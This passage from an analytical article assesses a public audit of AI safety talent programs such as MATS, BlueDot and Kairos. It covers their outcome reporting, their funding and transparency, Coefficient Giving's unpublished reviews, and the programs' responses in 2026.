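- She argues that the strongest numbers appear in the weakest documents. LASR Labs fits this, with 90 percent in a recruitment post. Talos does not, because the 70 percent in its donation appeal is lower than the 78 percent in MATS's survey report.
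- She counts two programs that publish caveats with their headline rate, but she credits both MATS and ARENA with reporting limitations and quotes a caveat from AI Safety Camp's assessment. That seems to make three, unless she applied a stricter rule.
- Her estimate that at least $70 million has gone into these programs is safe but low. The $50 million that she reports for Kairos and the $35 million for BlueDot already exceed it.

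She also says that several organisations contradict themselves, for example by giving different job-offer rates in a blog post and a job advertisement. She chose not to name them and assumes they left old figures online.

These mistakes don't affect her main finding that none of the programs has published a comparison group, but they are a reason to recheck any entry before relying on it.

### Money and openness

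Thomas-Walters concludes that rigour "appears to run inversely to funding" and that the richest organisations share the fewest details. The table shows the cases with available funding figures.

| Program | Money | Main public evidence on outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Camp | $189,000 spent on its tenth edition | A commissioned outside assessment |
| MATS | About $20.9 million in cash donations in 2025 | A long survey report from 2024, with a response rate |
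| BlueDot Impact | $35 million raised | One line giving 25 percent, and an older study of its 2022 course |
| Kairos | $50 million raised | A retrospective on about 80 people, which Kairos itself calls shallow |

The claim depends mostly on the contrast between the camp and the two organisations at the bottom. MATS doesn't fit the pattern, and Thomas-Walters herself calls it one of the most transparent programs in the audit. BlueDot fits only if one ignores its much more careful study of the 2022 course. She gives no funding figures for LASR or Talos, two of her main examples of thin reporting. Four organisations are too few to establish a trend, especially when two of them are arguable cases.

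Her claim that the camp has never had a grant from a major funder is also debatable. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $200,000 for it in 2025, more than the full cost of a recent edition.

Kidd replied that the camp probably sought an outside review because its fundraising was failing, while better-funded programs had little incentive to do the same. The camp was short of money when Arb's report came out, which is consistent with this explanation. Kidd called this a selection effect, but it does little to defend the richer programs, because if programs commission public reviews only when they are short of money, donors will have the least evidence about the programs that spend the most.

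Kidd also said that MATS has the most money of these programs and tries to share a lot of data. The claim about data is fair, but whether MATS has the most money depends on how one counts, since Kairos's $50 million is more than twice what MATS received in 2025.

Whether a program publishes its data may depend more on how many funders it has to persuade than on how wealthy it is. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $15.5 million received through Coefficient Giving in 2025 and another $4.6 million from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Coefficient Giving. Together they supplied 96 percent of MATS's cash that year. A program in this position can send its data to one office and never publish them, whereas AI Safety Camp has to convince dozens of strangers on a donation website.

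ML4Good's experience supports this explanation. It wrote its impact assessment for a funding application and kept it private until the audit appeared. A funder had presumably read it by then, but applicants to the program had no access to it.

### Coefficient Giving's public record on MATS

Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has done several highly detailed internal investigations of MATS's impact and published none of them. Kidd expects it did the same for its other large grantees. Coefficient Giving does not appear to have described these reviews publicly, so outsiders don't know what they measured, whether they included a comparison group or what they found.

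The grants are easy to confirm. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024), published before the grantmaker changed its name, reports two grants to MATS in June 2024 totalling $3,382,029. MATS lists payments of $3,000,000 and $382,029 that year, which add up to the same sum. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $2,641,368 for the program through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the charity that then handled MATS's money. The grantmaker's published account of that earlier grant describes the program and the purpose of the money but does not assess results.

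*The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) is the fullest public statement of Coefficient Giving's reasoning. Bergal works on the team there that funds MATS, BlueDot and similar projects, and argues that such projects have had large and predictable effects on people's careers. The main evidence is two surveys, from 2020 and 2023, of people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. In the 2023 survey, respondents named the four most important influences on their careers without being shown a list. Sixty percent named at least one program or organisation that Bergal's team was funding.

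| Influence named in 2023 | Respondents, out of 329 |
|---|---|
| University groups | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser | 66 |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 |
| MATS, under its earlier name SERI MATS | 6 |

The survey mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS had only just begun, so the low number for MATS doesn't reflect poorly on the program. But it does mean the survey contains almost no evidence about the team's best-known research fellowship.

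Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses. The team recruited respondents ad hoc, partly through organisations that do this kind of work themselves. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have reminded them of programs that Coefficient Giving funds. The team tries to correct for some of these effects when it uses the data, but Bergal gives only the uncorrected table.

Even with a perfect sample, the survey would have the main weakness of a job list that omits the total number of participants: it can't show what share of them entered the field. The survey sampled people who were already in the field or well on the way to it, so university groups would have 82 mentions whether they had reached 1,000 students or 100,000.

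Bergal adds testimonials from people whose work Bergal considers important, and says the testimonials are somewhat cherry-picked. In one, Marius Hobbhahn repeats that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. But the longer account also credits personal grants, people who encouraged the idea and the philanthropists who first funded Apollo. Several funders could therefore also claim Apollo as a success.

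Some of these cautions have disappeared as the survey result has spread. The main text of *AI safety fieldbuilding*, an 80,000 Hours career guide, gives the figure as "over 60%" and offers it as a reason to think such programs work, without mentioning how the funder found its respondents. 80,000 Hours was the second most common influence in the survey, and Bergal names it among the team's biggest grantees.

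The same guide estimates BlueDot's impact. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. 80,000 Hours reasons that if the courses made each of these people even 10 percent more likely to join the field, BlueDot would be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. But the 10 percent is an assumption. With 1 percent the answer would be about 10 careers, and a reader can't tell from the outcome figures which percentage is closer to the truth.

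### Standards for careers programs

In August 2026, another Coefficient Giving team, which does not fund MATS from this budget, reviewed its first open call for careers programs. The team received 474 applications and awarded about $13.1 million to 28 organisations in areas such as global health and animal welfare (Coefficient Giving, *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP*, 2026).

The team saw "a wide range" in how applicants monitor their outcomes, and is considering an internal project to set and share clearer standards. The variation is a fairly serious problem because the team judged many of the career-advising programs by how many career changes they could bring about for their budget, so it needed good estimates of those changes from organisations that track them in very different ways. Its models imply about $5,500 of social benefit for each dollar granted, though the team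 calls the estimates early and uncertain.

One of the grants supports the ODI Fellowship, which places young economists in the governments of poorer countries, in measuring its long-term effects on careers and institutions. This is encouraging for anyone who wants better evidence, because it means at least one part of Coefficient Giving will fund a placement program's study of its own effects.

### Private reviews and public ones

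Kidd first argued that an independent analysis is not necessarily better than the usual arrangement, in which Coefficient Giving evaluates its own grantees in depth. Evaluating AI safety work takes detailed knowledge of new research and of how AI might develop, and Coefficient Giving employs a large share of the people who have it. An outsider could count jobs, papers and citations but might badly misjudge their value. Kidd's example was the unresolved dispute over reinforcement learning from human feedback.

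One critic saw this as another case of AI safety grantees claiming that their field is too unusual for the normal rules. The critic also distinguished an evaluator's job from that of a grantmaker, which looks for the best use of its money among the options it has. GiveWell, which recommends charities in global health, decides whether to fund treatments for diarrhoea but relies on specialists to measure whether the treatments work. Similarly, Coefficient Giving may be very good at choosing among AI safety programs without having measured the effects of any of them.

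Another participant doubted that expertise in AI safety makes someone good at impact analysis, since few people in the field have trained in it. They also thought disagreement about what counts as a good outcome would not prevent a review, because any reviewer must have some criteria and can state them before starting.

Kidd then conceded that an independent analysis by a capable team would "obviously" be preferable to an internal or grantmaker-led one. Kidd supported the idea of a GiveWell for AI safety and would fund it if that weren't a conflict of interest. Kidd's remaining objection was that such a team would need people who understand AI safety strategy, and AI safety grantmakers are already struggling to hire them.

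That limits new evaluations, but it doesn't explain why existing ones stay private. One participant suggested that Coefficient Giving start by publishing its own rough calculations for grants above $10 million, which would require no new evaluators. Confidentiality may be part of the reason it hasn't. A review could contain frank opinions about named researchers, and grantees might share less if they expected everything to become public. Another participant wondered whether publication would distort the funder's decision-making. A summary with the method, the number of people traced and the main result would avoid most of these problems.

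A private review can serve the funder well but help no one else. Applicants can't use it to choose a program, other donors can't check it, and rival programs can't learn from it. Outsiders also can't find its mistakes, whereas a commenter was able to do so with Holton's rough calculation for AI Safety Camp.

The funder and the program also have close working ties. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a placement for fellows with Coefficient Giving's technical grantmaking team, where they help lead investigations of possible grants. This is a different team from Bergal's, and the placement is not evidence that anyone has judged MATS too kindly. Some overlap is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it makes an outside check more valuable.

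One participant, who did not want more evaluation, suggested half in jest studying whether hiring impact analysts works, and would rather have given the money to a talented manager with a short-term target. This person was confident that the programs work and thought that, at worst, they do no harm. But whether they work is the question in dispute, and a program can do harm by using money and mentors' time that would have achieved more elsewhere.

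### Inferring quality from a large grant

A large grant from a well-informed funder is some evidence that a program is good. Coefficient Giving could see MATS's unpublished data, and it increased its funding for MATS from $3.4 million in the June 2024 grants to about $15.5 million in 2025. It would be unlikely to have done this if its investigations had found that the program achieved nothing.

But a funder can back a program that it thinks will probably fail. Suppose it funds anything that it expects to return at least three times its cost, and it gives one program a 30 percent chance of returning 20 times its cost and a 70 percent chance of returning nothing. The expected return is six times the cost, so the funder backs the program. People who expect a catastrophe by default have particular reason to make bets like this.

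The size of a grant also depends on how much a program can spend. MATS was planning larger cohorts and an extra cohort each year, while an equally good program that trains 15 people at a time would have received far less. Grantmakers also have limited time for each decision. Bergal's team has 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025, or around $14 million per person.

An outsider can reasonably conclude from the grant that Coefficient Giving expected MATS to be a better use of the money than its other options. The grant doesn't support any particular headline rate, and it is weak evidence that MATS changed its alumni's careers, because a funder could value the program mainly for getting people into jobs faster or helping employers choose among candidates.

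### Responses in 2026

ML4Good reacted fastest to the audit. Someone from the program wrote in the discussion that the audit had prompted the program to publish its assessment the day before.

MATS's response is harder to date. The audit quotes Coefficient Giving's review of 27 August 2026, so it can't be older than that. MATS began taking applications for an impact analyst around 4 September and may well have planned the job before anyone there had read the audit.

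MATS is unusually frank in its job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026). It writes that it directs tens of millions of dollars a year towards safety and security research, yet its understanding of its own impact is "more qualitative than it should be". The analyst will decide what data MATS collects on fellows' careers and research, put its historical records in order, and estimate the value of one more fellow or mentor. The analyst will also design checks on the data, including review by a random sample of informed evaluators. The salary of $140,000 to $185,000 is less than 1 percent of the cash donations MATS received in 2025.

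Kidd's reply to the audit had treated speeding up careers as more important than counterfactual placements. The advertisement's standard is "counterfactual, marginal impact — not raw outcome counts". These positions are compatible if MATS counts a job that starts a year earlier as counterfactual impact, but the advertisement sets a stricter standard than the program has used for any headline rate it has published.

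MATS doesn't promise to make the results public. The analyst will report to the program director and present findings to the people who run the program and choose its mentors and fellows. MATS could therefore learn much more about its effects while applicants still see one percentage on the home page.

Kairos is building a database called Talent Commons, which will let organisations share information about program participants and job applicants with their consent. Thomas-Walters thinks it would provide most of the infrastructure for a study across several programs. It could at least show how often two programs count the same person as a success. The consent requirement is proper, but it may reintroduce nonresponse bias if people who have left the field are less willing to join. The database would also need to include applicants the programs rejected, who have the least reason to join.

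Thomas-Walters is considering a follow-up on whether AI safety lacks talent or lacks jobs for the talent it has. She would look at how long vacancies stay open, how often employers readvertise them, how many people apply for each kind of role, and why searches fail. She has asked employers for their hiring data.

As of early December 2026, no outside evaluation of any of the 17 programs appears to have come out since the audit. MATS wanted its analyst to start by 1 December, so any results from that work are probably months away.
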